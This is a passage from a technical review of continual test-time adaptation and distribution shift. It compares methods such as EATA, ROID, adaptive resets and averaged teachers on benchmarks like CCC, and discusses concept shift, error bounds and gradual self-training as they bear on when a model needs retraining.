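A gentler alternative is to pull the model back a little with every update. EATA does this by adding a penalty to its loss:

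λ × Σ ω_i × (θ_i − θ_0,i)²

where θ_0,i is the original value of weight i, ω_i estimates how much that weight affects the model's predictions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can change unimportant weights freely but pays heavily for changing important ones.

How well long-running adaptation works seems to depend on the details. EATA scored 8.7% on CCC-Hard in Press and colleagues' tests but only 0.8%, below the unadapted model, when Lim and colleagues reran it. Without labels, a model's owner would have trouble telling which result to expect.

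ROID, a method from 2024, instead mixes some of the original weights back in after each update:

new weights = α × updated weights + (1 − α) × original weights

If α is 0.99, an update keeps only 37% of its effect after 100 more updates. By Vray and colleagues' formula, the variance then cannot exceed that of 49 unanchored updates, however long the model runs. In Lim and colleagues' tests, ROID without resets beat ETA with fixed resets on all three versions of CCC, so the 2023 finding that simple resets beat everything else no longer holds.

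Anchoring limits how far the model can adapt. If the best weights for current conditions are far from the original ones, anchoring pulls the model back toward the original weights at every step. The model also soon loses what it learned last month.

### Resetting when the predictions narrow

A fixed schedule can reset a model that is working well, or fail to reset one that is collapsing. Lim and colleagues measured the effect of resetting ETA every 1,000 updates on CCC-Hard. About 40% of the resets lowered accuracy over the next ten batches, by an average of 11.6 points, while the others raised it by an average of 4.3. After a harmful reset, the model took an average of 214 batches to recover.

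Their own method, Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), looks for signs of collapse in the predictions. For each batch, it averages the model's raw score for each class and converts these averages into probabilities p_c. It then calculates the prediction concentration:

C = Σ p_c log p_c

This is entropy with the sign reversed. With 1,000 classes, C runs from about −6.9, when the predictions are spread evenly, up to 0, when they all fall on one class. ASR then decides whether to reset, and how much:

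1. Compare C with its running average over earlier batches.
2. If C is no higher, update the average and carry on adapting.
3. If C is higher, return a share r of the layers to their original weights, starting from the output end, where r = 0.5 + 20 × (C − average), up to a maximum of 1.
4. After a reset, restart the average at about −6.2, which is high enough to prevent another reset before it settles.

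If C exceeds the average by 0.01, ASR resets the last 70% of the layers, and at 0.025 or more it resets every layer. It starts from the output because earlier research found that wrong labels damage the layers nearest the output first. A penalty also draws the weights towards an average of their earlier adapted values, so that the model keeps some of what it learned before the reset.

After a harmful reset, a model with ASR took an average of 32 batches to recover instead of 214. Lim and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using ROID on a CCC-Hard run, and found that the timing and the partial resets mattered most. Accuracy fell from 21.4% with the full method to 17.2% with resets at a fixed interval, 16.0% when every reset covered all layers, and 20.2% without the penalty. Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, also found that better timing helped, with resets triggered by changes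 in the predictions scoring 2 to 3 points higher than fixed resets in runs of a million images on CCC-Medium.

High concentration can come from collapse or from a herd of deer in front of the camera, and unlabelled data isn't enough to tell them apart. Lim and colleagues argue that a false alarm does little harm, because a batch of similar images would have skewed the next update anyway. On one stream, a more sensitive trigger improved accuracy despite causing more false alarms.

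The settings are a bigger concern. Lim and colleagues compared five formulas for calculating the speed of the running average from how often the adapted and original models disagree. Three gave about 21% on CCC-Hard, but the other two gave 4.1% and 0.3%. The team chose its settings using labels from a small part of one CCC-Hard run, and an owner facing a new kind of shift wouldn't have such labels.

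### Stable but inaccurate

Lim and colleagues tested ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16, a larger, transformer-based network. The table gives accuracy on CCC in per cent.

| Network | Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No adaptation | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-50 | ETA | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-50 | ETA, fixed resets | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| ResNet-50 | ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
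| ResNet-50 | ROID, fixed resets | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ResNet-50 | ROID, adaptive resets | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |
| ViT-B-16 | No adaptation | 54.9 | 41.7 | 14.8 |
| ViT-B-16 | ROID | 60.9 | 52.2 | 14.3 |
| ViT-B-16 | ROID, adaptive resets | 61.5 | 53.6 | 28.1 |

Adaptive resets improve on fixed resets everywhere, and on CCC-Hard they raise ResNet-50's accuracy by 6.8 points. Lim and colleagues correctly describe this as a 44% improvement, but that makes the result sound better than it is, because the model still gets more than three quarters of the images wrong.

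Even the best result in the table, 61.5%, is an error of 38.5%, far above the 15% ceiling in the earlier example, so an owner with that ceiling would have to replace the model whether or not it had collapsed. Avoiding collapse is also easier than staying accurate. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) introduces PeTTA, a method designed to detect when a model is heading for collapse and adjust its adaptation. PeTTA stayed above the unadapted ResNet-50 on all three versions, but its scores of 36.9%, 22.6% and 6.0% are lower than those Press and colleagues got from new statistics alone.

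A stronger starting model can help as much as adaptation. The unadapted ViT-B-16 beats the best adapted ResNet-50 by 3.5 points on Easy, trails it by about 1 on Medium and loses clearly on Hard. Press and colleagues measured an unadapted ViT-B-16 at 22.0% on Hard, which would nearly match the adapted ResNet-50. Their result may differ because they used different pretrained weights. The larger network needs about four times as much computing per image, but adaptation also adds computing, and ROID with adaptive resets took 2.4 times as long per batch as ETA. The unadapted network also can't collapse. An owner who can run both may still gain from combining them, as the last row shows.

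None of these tests includes a model retrained on the corrupted images, so they can't show how much of the remaining error comes from staleness. Heavy data augmentation improved ResNet-50 more than new statistics did on ImageNet-C, which suggests that retraining could remove much of that error.

### Averaged teachers

CoTTA, a method from 2022, uses two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. The student learns from the teacher's predictions, and the teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. Averaging smooths out the noise in individual updates, so the teacher's predictions should be better pseudo-labels than the student's own. CoTTA also resets a random 0.1% of the student's weights to their original values at every update.

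Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, show why this only delays the build-up of errors. With the usual setting, each update keeps 99.9% of the teacher and adds 0.1% of the student. After n updates, the teacher's weights are

0.999ⁿ × original weights + a weighted average of all the student's past weights

The original weights make up 37% of the teacher after 1,000 updates and less than 1% after 5,000. From then on, the teacher consists almost entirely of past students and passes their errors on to the next one.

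Sójka and colleagues tested CoTTA's training loss on ImageNet-C without the method's other parts. With an averaged teacher, accuracy was 27.3% over one pass through the corruptions but 7.9% over 20 passes. With a frozen teacher, which kept its original weights, accuracy was 28.8% over one pass and 31.3% over 20. The averaged teacher's accuracy started to fall after about two passes, or 150,000 images. A camera that classifies one image per second would reach that point in less than two days, while a company that makes 10,000 predictions a month would take 15 months.

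Both kinds of teacher were also tested in four complete methods, on five long streams with two batch sizes. Accuracy ended up at least one percentage point below the unadapted model in 21 of 40 tests with averaged teachers, compared with 3 of 40 with frozen teachers.

Freezing the teacher sacrifices some ability to adapt. Over 20 passes through ImageNet-C with batches of 64, the full version of CoTTA scored 52.8% with its averaged teacher and 35.4% with a frozen one. On CCC, the averaged teacher scored 8.3% and the frozen one 26.3%. The better choice also depends on how long the model will run. With an average that moved ten times more slowly than usual, CoTTA did better than with a frozen teacher over 20 passes, but much worse over 100. An owner who knows the date of the next retraining could choose the teacher to suit the length of the run, but one who hopes to postpone retraining indefinitely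 would be safer with the frozen teacher.

Averaging had looked more reliable in shorter tests. In *Evaluating Continual Test-Time Adaptation for Contextual and Semantic Domain Shifts* (2022), CoTTA kept improving over repeated passes through paintings, clip art and sketches, while Tent quickly got worse. But Sójka and colleagues found that CoTTA fell below the unadapted model on the same kinds of image. The earlier study used an effective batch size of 600 instead of 64, which makes updates steadier and far less frequent.

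### Stored models for conditions that return

Some shifts come and go, such as night, snow or the glare of a low sun. A model that has just adapted to snow may have lost its adjustments for night. ReservoirTTA, Vray and colleagues' method, keeps a separate set of adapted weights for each condition:

1. Summarise the look of each batch by how much the early features of a separate, fixed network vary.
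2. Compare this summary with those of the conditions already stored.
3. If none is close enough, create a new set of weights by copying the stored set whose predictions on the batch are most confident and varied.
4. Update only the set that matches the batch best.
5. Predict with a weighted average of the stored sets.

The method needs little storage because it saves only the weights that adapt and caps the number of sets. *Subspace Optimization for Backpropagation-Free Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also stores adjustments for past conditions, each about 0.009 megabytes, so a thousand would fit in 9 megabytes. Checking them is a greater burden than storing them, since an owner who approves each model before use would have many to approve.

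Storing each condition's parameters separately does not prevent collapse within a condition. Adding ReservoirTTA to ETA raised accuracy on CCC-Medium from 19.0% to 42.0%. On CCC-Hard, it raised accuracy only from 0.3% to 1.2%, which is no better than an unadapted model. Adding ReservoirTTA to ROID gave 50.9% on CCC-Easy, 40.9% on CCC-Medium and 13.7% on CCC-Hard, slightly better than ROID alone.

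*SloMo-Fast* (Iftee, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) argues that resets such as ASR's do harm when conditions return, because they erase knowledge the model will need again. The objection is fair for full resets but less convincing for partial ones. When Lim and colleagues repeated four corruptions 20 times, ROID with ASR improved from 35.7% in the first round to 43.0% in the last, and ROID with ReservoirTTA improved from 31.5% to 37.1%. ROID with fixed full resets stayed at about 36%.

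Stored models can be reused when old conditions return, as snow does every winter, but they are little use against changes that mostly don't reverse, such as changes in phones and hairstyles over a decade.

### Corruptions and real change

CCC resembles some real shifts, such as dust gathering on a lens or fog turning to rain. But it is harsher than most model owners should expect, because its conditions never stop changing and few owners would keep using a model that scored 1.3%.

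CCC is too easy in other ways. All 7.5 million images in a run come from the same 50,000 photographs, so each photograph appears about 150 times with different crops and corruptions. No new kinds of object appear, and the classes stay equally common. The correct labels don't change either, so a photograph of a goat is still labeled "goat" after fog is added. CCC therefore tests only covariate shift, which is also the only kind of shift that Maharana and colleagues cover in their survey of continual adaptation.

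Sójka and colleagues tested changes of style, a slightly more realistic kind of shift. They adapted a model trained on photographs to other kinds of picture, including paintings and sketches, and repeated the sequence 20 times. The unadapted model scored 54.7%. The best method, which used a frozen teacher, scored 64.4%, but Tent fell to 18.4%. So the gains can last for shifts other than blur and noise, although the test reused the same pictures in every round, and real data would not repeat like this.

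Two recent benchmarks use images in their real order. *ADVMEM* (2025) uses short video sequences that each follow one object, so neighbouring images are closely related, as they would be for a camera in use. It then creates the distribution shift by adding artificial corruptions to the images.

Swinnen and Tuytelaars (2026), in *Remembering by Reconstructing*, recorded video with camera glasses in five environments, then filmed a continuous walk through all five and the unfamiliar places between them. The task is to mark where each of 32 kinds of thing appears in each frame. The changes of scene and their timing are real, but another model supplied the labels, so the scores measure agreement with that model. A single walk also can't show what happens over months, as the places change.

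Their method uses labelled data to train a small set of additional weights for each environment, then freezes that set. During use, the model changes only the proportions in which it combines the sets, adjusting them every 16 frames to get better at filling in hidden parts of recent frames. Because it adjusts so few numbers, it has less room to drift than a model that rewrites its own layers, and the owner can test each set before deployment. But every new environment needs labelled data and more training, so retraining is smaller but still necessary.

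## Which shifts, and how large, these methods cannot handle

Robust training and test-time adaptation can fail because of the kind of shift or its size. If the right answers change while the inputs stay the same, unlabelled data can't help, however small the change. Adaptation can sometimes keep up with changing inputs, depending on how much they change between updates.

### Changes that leave no trace in the inputs

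Suppose a lender receives the same mix of applications as before, but a change in the economy has reversed the right answer for 20% of them. This is a pure concept shift, because P(Y | X) has changed and P(X) has not. A short argument shows that no method can detect or correct it from unlabelled applications:

1. The result of any such method depends only on the old training data, the unlabelled applications and perhaps some random numbers.
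2. The change affects none of these, because an unlabelled application contains X but not Y.
3. The method is therefore exactly as likely to raise an alarm, or to produce any particular model, as it would have been without the change.

A previously perfect model now gets 20% of applications wrong. A method might happen to reverse the right 20% of its answers, but it would be just as likely to do so if nothing had changed, and would then be wrong about those 20%. With two possible answers, a prediction for an affected application is right either with the change or without it, never both. Every model therefore satisfies

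error without the change + error with the change ≥ 20%

No method can guarantee an error below 10% in both cases. Robust training could aim for 10% in both if the developer knew which applications might be affected, but the lender would then have to accept a 10% error for as long as nothing changed.

The argument also applies when the inputs change, because the new inputs can be consistent with several sets of right answers. Adaptation methods deal with this ambiguity by adding an assumption, such as that each class still looks the same, but it may be impossible to tell from the inputs if the assumption is false.

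Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested a monitor for networks such as TabPFN, which read a table of labelled examples together with the new cases and predict the answers without further training. The monitor briefly trains the network's last layers to contradict the network's original predictions on a new batch while still getting some labelled old cases right. This is easier when the new batch is unlike the old data, so the monitor raises an alarm when this training succeeds unusually well. It detected many harmful changes in the inputs. But it uses no labels from the new batch, so if only the right answers changed, it would be no more likely to raise an alarm than if nothing had changed, however many predictions had become wrong.

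*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) contains a similar proof for models that rank company shares. If only the link between inputs and returns changes, an alarm based on the inputs has an AUC of exactly 0.5 for telling bad periods from good ones, however many shares it covers. Only an alarm that uses the returns can be guaranteed to do better.

A model's owner can detect a large concept shift with very few labels. If a perfect model starts getting 20% of cases wrong, 14 randomly chosen labelled cases have a 96% chance of including at least one mistake. Smaller changes require more labels. The owner needs about 250 to have an 80% chance of noticing that an error rate has risen from 10% to 15%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. That is often far fewer than retraining requires, though a lender still has to wait to see whether borrowers default. The owner may also learn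 of the change from other sources, such as news of a new bankruptcy law.

### How common concept shift is in tables

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces WhyShift, a benchmark for measuring how much of a model's lost accuracy comes from concept shift. It uses census records, taxi trips and road accidents, and most of its tests train a model on data from one place and evaluate it on data from another.

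To separate the two kinds of shift, they weight the old and new data so that both have the same mix of inputs. If p(x) and q(x) are the old and new frequencies of an input, its frequency in the shared mix is proportional to

p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

so an input that is rare in either dataset gets little weight. Because the inputs in the shared mix are the same, any difference between the model's error on the old answers and on the new ones must come from concept shift. The rest of the lost accuracy comes from covariate shift.

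In the earlier lending example, self-employed applicants went from 20% to 40% of the total, which makes the shared mix 72% salaried and 28% self-employed. Suppose the model's error stays at 5% for salaried applicants but rises from 20% to 40% for self-employed ones. Its overall error then rises from 8% to 19%. On the shared mix, it rises from 9.2% to 14.8%, so concept shift accounts for 5.6 of the 11 percentage points.

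Liu and colleagues examined 169 pairs of old and new data for which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87% of the pairs, concept shift accounted for more than half of the fall. They also give details for seven examples:

| Task | Old data → new data | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share from concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
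| Moving house | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Road accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income (artificial shift) | Mostly young → mostly older | 11.2 | 0% |

Concept shift is probably common in tables because they leave out many factors that affect the outcome. Two people with the same age, education and job can have very different incomes if one lives in California and the other in Puerto Rico, since the table doesn't record the state of the local economy. This is probably less of a problem for images, because a photograph of a deer usually contains everything needed to recognise the deer.

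The row for 2010 to 2017 is the most relevant to retraining decisions, and concept shift played only a small part there. The headline figure of 87% mainly describes the effect of moving a model to a new place. A model that stays in one place may face less concept shift over time, as Ozechi's study of card transactions also suggests. But two datasets are not enough to establish this, and a recession or a new law could quickly change the answers.

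Concept shift also makes it harder to choose a model in advance. When covariate shift dominated, the models that did best on the old data generally did best on the new data too. Accuracy on the old data explained 84% of the variation in accuracy on the new data for the artificial age shift and 75% for the shift from 2010 to 2017, but only 19% for income in Puerto Rico and 4% for road accidents in Oregon.

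*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised in 2025), an expanded version of the earlier study, tested 45 methods on eight datasets. Concept shift was still the most common kind, and robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and its settings affected the results more than the uncertainty set or its radius did. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which uses 7,650 pairs of places, the main difficulty is that the old data lacks information about the new relationship between inputs and answers.

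Every large pretrained model for tables tested in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) did worse under shift, with gaps of 0.003 to 0.060 depending on the kind of shift. One version of TabPFN is trained for robustness on simulated data whose underlying relationships change over time. Nguyen and colleagues found that it did not close the gap on their 14 datasets and made performance measurably worse on three.

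If an owner has to buy labels, some may be more useful than others. Liu and colleagues train one model on the old labels and another on the new ones, then look for the kinds of case where the two disagree most. When they compared California with Puerto Rico, the models disagreed most about college-educated people in business and education jobs. The owner could focus further labelling on such a group, although finding it requires some new labels first.

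### A bound on the error after a shift

When the inputs do move, theory can limit the damage under some conditions. The best-known result is a bound that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010 for problems with two classes:

error on new data ≤ error on old data + ½d + λ

Both d and λ depend on the class of models the developer is considering, such as all linear classifiers. Half the divergence, ½d, is the largest change between the old and new data in how often any two models in the class disagree. The joint error λ is the lowest sum of old and new error that any single model in the class can achieve.

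Suppose the deployed model gets 5% of the old data wrong, ½d is 15 points, and the best joint model gets 2% of the old data and 2% of the new data wrong, so λ is 4%. The bound follows in three steps:

1. On the old data, the deployed model and the joint model disagree on at most 5% + 2% = 7% of cases, because at least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree.
2. Their rate of disagreement can rise by at most 15 points, so they disagree on at most 22% of the new data.
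3. Where they agree, the deployed model is wrong only if the joint model is wrong too, which adds at most 2%. The new error is at most 24%.

An owner can roughly estimate the old error from old labels and the divergence from unlabelled inputs. But λ includes an error on the new data, which can't be measured without new labels. In the example where 20% of the answers are reversed, a previously perfect model has an old error of zero, and the divergence is zero because the inputs have not changed. But λ is at least 20%, because every model's old and new errors add up to at least that much. An owner who ignored λ would wrongly expect no mistakes.

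The bound can also be far too high. If a new camera leaves a faint pattern on its photographs, two networks might agree on every old photograph and disagree on every new one because one of them reacts to the pattern. Half the divergence is then 100 points, so the bound is at least 100% even if the deployed model ignores the pattern and is as accurate as before. A high upper bound is therefore not evidence that a model will fail. The argument about reversed answers is much stronger because it gives a minimum error that no method can avoid.

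Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out another weakness in later bounds that separate the two kinds of shift. If some new inputs lie outside the range of the old ones, the old data do not determine the right answers there, so the measured concept shift could take any value. Their own bound matches new cases with nearby old ones:

new error ≤ old error + a × (distance between the inputs) + b × (difference between the answers of matched cases)

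The constant a is larger if small changes in the input can change the model's loss sharply, and b depends on the loss function. The bound was tested on a contest to predict enzyme stability, with 60 enzyme families for training and 120 others for testing. It was generally just above the true error, and it showed that concept shift between families was the main reason contestants' models had failed. For object recognition across photographs, paintings and sketches, the bound was much looser but still rose and fell with the true error.

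Estimating the bound's last term again requires labels for the new data, and an owner who has those labels can measure the model's error directly. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining why a model failed than for predicting how long it will stay accurate.

### Why speed matters as well as distance

Suppose two narrow classes of equal size, A and B, sit on a line at −2 and +2, and a classifier separates them with a threshold at 0. Each month both classes move by +1. The owner refits the classifier on its own pseudo-labels, which puts the threshold halfway between the two groups:

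| Month | Position of A | Position of B | Threshold before refitting | Threshold after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Every pseudo-label is correct, and after five months the classifier still makes no mistakes. If both classes instead jump by +5 at once, they land at 3 and 7, on the same side of the old threshold. The classifier then labels everything B, so half its labels are wrong, and refitting on them cannot make it recognize class A again.

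The total distance is the same in both cases. Adaptation works as long as neither class reaches the threshold between updates, so each step must be shorter than 2. An owner who refitted the classifier only every three months would misclassify class A at the first update, even though the classes were moving gradually.

The monthly steps include a concept shift, because an input at +2 belongs to B at the start and to A in month 4. Refitting can follow this shift because the inputs visibly move and the classes never jump past the threshold. After the sudden jump, the inputs would look the same if A were at 7 and B at 3. Someone who knew that A always lies left of B could repair the classifier, but the unlabelled data do not show this.

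### Gradual self-training

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, call this procedure gradual self-training and prove a limit on how fast its mistakes can grow. Their main theorem concerns linear classifiers for two classes, under these assumptions:

- At every stage, some linear classifier separates the classes with few exceptions and leaves a margin between its boundary and the data.
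- No example moves as far as the width of the margin in one step.
- The share of each class stays the same.

The loss in the theorem counts every mistake and also gives a partial penalty to correct answers that fall within the margin. If each step covers at most a fraction k of the margin, then

loss after one step ≤ 2/(1 − k) × loss before + lowest achievable loss + sampling error

The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of unlabelled examples at each stage. With k = 0.2, the multiplier is 2.5, so the bound after T steps is 2.5^(T+1) times the sum of the initial loss and the sampling error. Even with unlimited unlabelled data, an initial loss of 1% gives a bound of about 6% after one step and 98% after four. If the initial loss is zero and the classes remain perfectly separable, the loss stays at zero, as in the example with A and B.

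Kumar and colleagues also construct a case in which the loss grows exponentially, as this bound allows. It roughly doubles every two steps until it reaches 50%, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Under stronger assumptions, the errors don't build up. If each class is a round Gaussian cloud, the steps are small and the starting classifier is close to the best one, gradual self-training finds the best classifier at every stage. An owner can rarely be sure that real data meet these assumptions.

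They tested the method on three datasets. In the first, two Gaussian clouds changed position and shape. In the second, handwritten digits gradually turned by up to 60 degrees. The third used portraits from the same collection as Yearbook, with labels for the first 2,000 (1905–1935), no labels for the next 14,000, and a test on 2,000 from 1969–1973. These were the accuracies on the final stage, in per cent:

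| Method | Gaussian clouds | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 47.7 | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| Self-training on the final stage only | 49.6 | 33.0 | 76.9 |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data at once | 92.5 | 38.0 | 78.9 |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8 | 87.9 | 83.8 |

The third and fourth methods used the same unlabelled data, so most of the gain on the digits came from using the data in order. On the portraits, gradual self-training was 8.5 points more accurate than no adaptation, which recovered a little over a third of the drop from the original classifier's 98% accuracy in its own period. Some of the remaining drop may be because the later portraits are harder to classify, as on Yearbook.

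Gradual self-training needs the examples themselves to change gradually, as well as the mix. In another test on the digits, instead of turning the images little by little, Kumar and colleagues mixed in images already turned by 55 to 60 degrees, raising their share by 5% at each step until it reached 100% after 20 steps. Gradual self-training then reached only 33.5% accuracy, compared with 33.0% from adapting directly to the final stage, because every new image was far from the old ones. A lender would face the same difficulty if a new kind of applicant slowly became more common, since the classifier would have no intermediate cases to learn from.

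The method also depends on how the owner refits the model. In the first month of the example with A and B, the old threshold already fits all of its own pseudo-labels, so it moves only because the refitting favours a wide margin. Neural networks need dropout or another form of regularisation for a similar purpose. When Kumar and colleagues removed the regularisation, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 45.8% on the digits and from 82.6% to 76.5% on the portraits.

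### Tighter bounds on gradual adaptation

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replace exponential growth with a sum. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound after T steps is

final loss ≤ initial loss + TΔ + T/√n + 1/√(nT)

where Δ is the average Wasserstein distance between the data at successive stages, counting both inputs and answers. TΔ is the length of the whole path, so a detour makes the bound worse. T/√n is the sampling error that builds up from refitting on finite data, and the last term shrinks as the model sees more data in total. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) gives the same interpretation of these terms.

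The bound suggests that an intermediate number of steps is best, because too few steps leave large jumps between them and too many let sampling errors build up. In experiments on rotated digits, recoloured digits, portraits and tabular data on forest types, the error first fell and then rose as the number of steps increased.

But the bound doesn't show why adaptation helps. An earlier lemma in the paper by Wang, Li and Zhao shows that the loss of any fixed classifier can change between two datasets by at most an amount proportional to the distance between them. That distance is at most TΔ, the length of the path, so a classifier that never adapts has a bound of the same form, without the extra sampling errors. The newer result shows that the loss need not grow uncontrollably under its assumptions, but the experiments are better evidence that gradual self-training beats leaving a model unchanged.

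### How long recovery takes

In *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) study how many batches a model needs to recover from one shift, rather than limits on its error after a series of shifts. That number depends on how well the loss the model can compute without labels, such as Tent's entropy, agrees with the true loss.

Write ψ for the unsupervised loss, ℓ for the true loss and ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which a loss rises fastest. Zhou and colleagues assume that

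∇ψ · ∇ℓ ≥ α‖∇ℓ‖² − ζ

In this formula, α is the alignment between the two losses, not the cost of retraining. When α is positive, steps that lower the unsupervised loss also tend to lower the true loss. The misalignment ζ allows for some steps in the wrong direction.

They define recovery as getting the true loss to within ε of a reference level, and keeping it there with high probability at each later batch. If ζ is small enough, the number of batches this takes is at most of order

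1/(Bα²ε) × log((D + ε)/ε)

where B is the batch size and D limits the size of the shift as a Wasserstein distance. Doubling the batch size halves the recovery time, while halving the alignment makes it four times as long. The size of the shift matters much less. With ε = 0.1, a tenfold increase in D from 1 to 10 makes recovery take only about 1.9 times as long. This is because each update removes a roughly constant fraction of the excess loss, so a larger shift just adds a few more rounds of shrinking.

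Zhou and colleagues also prove that, when alignment is perfect apart from scale (ζ = 0), any method using only noisy gradients of the unsupervised loss needs at least about 1/(Bα²ε) batches to recover in the worst case. A simulation with a single adjustable weight followed the formula closely. Recovery took 322 batches at an alignment of 0.05, 77 at 0.1 and 19 at 0.2. Because the simulation was built to satisfy the assumptions, it confirms the mathematics but does not show that real networks behave this way.

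Misalignment sets a floor below which the guarantee fails:

ε ≥ 2ζ/(αμδ)

where δ is the acceptable chance of missing the target and μ measures how steeply the losses rise away from their lowest points. With α = 0.2, μ = 1, δ = 0.1 and ζ = 0.001, the floor is 0.1. The theorem promises nothing better than that, however many batches arrive.

### Why large shifts are still hard

Large shifts can still be hard to handle, even though recovery time grows only logarithmically. The assumptions about alignment and the shape of the losses hold only within some distance of the original weights, and the theorem also assumes that the model stays in that region. A large shift may require weights far outside it.

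The jump from −2 and +2 to 3 and 7 shows how alignment can fail. The classifier labels both classes B, and Tent would lower the entropy by moving the threshold further left, which increases the classifier's confidence in those labels. Lowering the true loss would require moving the threshold right, so the theorem no longer applies.

"Recovery" is also a modest goal here, because it is measured against the true loss of the nearby model with the lowest *unsupervised* loss. If that model has a true loss of 0.8, recovering to within 0.1 means reaching 0.9, even if retraining would bring the loss down to 0.2. An adapting model could therefore fully recover in this sense and still need retraining.

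The size of the shift matters more when the data keep changing. Zhou and colleagues approximate a changing data stream by a series of stable periods. Their guarantee applies only if the allowed error, ε, is larger than a constant times the coarseness of that approximation, and the coarseness must be at least twice the largest change between two successive batches. The allowed error therefore grows in proportion to that largest change.

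Frequent shifts cause trouble too, because the model spends more of its time recovering. If each of K + 1 stable periods begins with a recovery of R batches, the share of a stream of N batches in which the loss misses its target is at most

δ + (K + 1) × R/N

With 1,000 batches, 10 stable periods, 20 batches for each recovery and δ = 0.05, the bound is 25%. If conditions changed every 20 batches, the model would never have time to recover, and the bound would be useless. Even this result assumes, rather than proves, that the model recovers in each period while the real data keep drifting slightly.

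### When images arrive in runs

Zhou and colleagues measured how well Tent's entropy aligned with the true loss in real networks. Average alignment was positive on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C (a similar set with 100 classes) and ImageNet-C, and Tent improved accuracy under all 15 corruptions in each. But alignment did not predict the size of the gain. CIFAR-10-C had the lowest alignment, 0.07, and the largest gain, 23 points, while CIFAR-100-C had an alignment of 0.71 and gained 14 points.

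They then changed the order of the ImageNet-C images so that images of the same class tended to arrive together, as they would in a video of a herd of deer:

| Order of the images | Alignment | Change in accuracy with Tent (points) | Corruptions with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.171 | +14.7 | 15 of 15 |
| Short runs of a class | 0.157 | +13.7 | 15 of 15 |
| Longer runs | 0.090 | +3.6 | 12 of 15 |
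| Very long runs | −0.028 | −12.7 | 0 of 15 |

With very long runs, the alignment turned negative and Tent collapsed. The corruptions were no more severe than before, so the order of the images caused this failure, not a larger shift in their appearance. Tent's use of batch statistics is a likely cause. If every image in a batch shows a deer, subtracting the batch average removes much of what distinguishes deer from other animals.

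Correlated images also slow recovery when the alignment stays positive, because they provide less new information. In the theory, a batch of 200 images counts as 40 independent ones if the measure of dependence falls to a quarter with each further batch. Larger batches can make up for that loss, but not for an alignment below zero. The resets described earlier only undo the damage after it has begun, and an owner can't measure the alignment without labels. The practical safeguard is to check for long runs of the same predicted class and pause adaptation when they appear, though this risks pausing it when the model has begun to collapse.

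### Limits by kind and size of shift

| Shift | Robust training | Adaptation without labels | Retraining on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class frequencies change, but each class looks the same | Limits the loss if the uncertainty set includes the new frequencies | Can correct even large changes if the classifier separates the classes well | Usually unnecessary |
| Known groups become more or less common | Group DRO can limit the error to that of the worst group | Has no reliable way to improve predictions for a neglected group | Useful if one group's error is too high |
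| Images become moderately blurred, noisy or dark | Helps most if training included similar changes | Often helps, but can slightly harm a model that is already accurate | Useful if the remaining error is too high |
| Inputs move far, in steps smaller than the margin | Offers no guarantee beyond the set's radius | Can follow the movement, but errors may build up | Needed from time to time |
| Inputs move far at once | Offers no guarantee beyond the set's radius | Can make wrong pseudo-labels permanent | Usually needed |
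| A new and very different group slowly grows | Offers no guarantee for a group missing from the training data | May gain almost nothing, as with the mixed-in rotated digits | Usually needed |
| Right answers change while the inputs stay the same | Can only trade accuracy now for accuracy later | Cannot detect or correct a change of any size | Needed |
| Inputs of one class arrive in long runs | A fixed model is unaffected | Can do worse than no adaptation | Unnecessary, because the answers have not changed |

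## The cost in accuracy on the original distribution

A robust model that makes extra mistakes from its first day has to avoid at least as many later, before the next retraining. In the earlier cost example, halving the growth of staleness justified losing at most 2.9 points of initial accuracy. Group DRO lowered average accuracy by between 1.4 and 3.5 points in Sagawa and colleagues' tests, and training against deliberate attacks has lowered accuracy much more. Part of this loss is unavoidable, but part comes from a shortage of data, and models can be made robust to some kinds of change without losing any accuracy.

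### Features that work now and fail later

The best-known argument that robustness must lower accuracy comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered very slightly to make a model fail. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a two-class task with one strong feature, which points to the right class 95% of the time, and thousands of weak features, each barely better than guessing. The average of the weak features is right more than 99% of the time.

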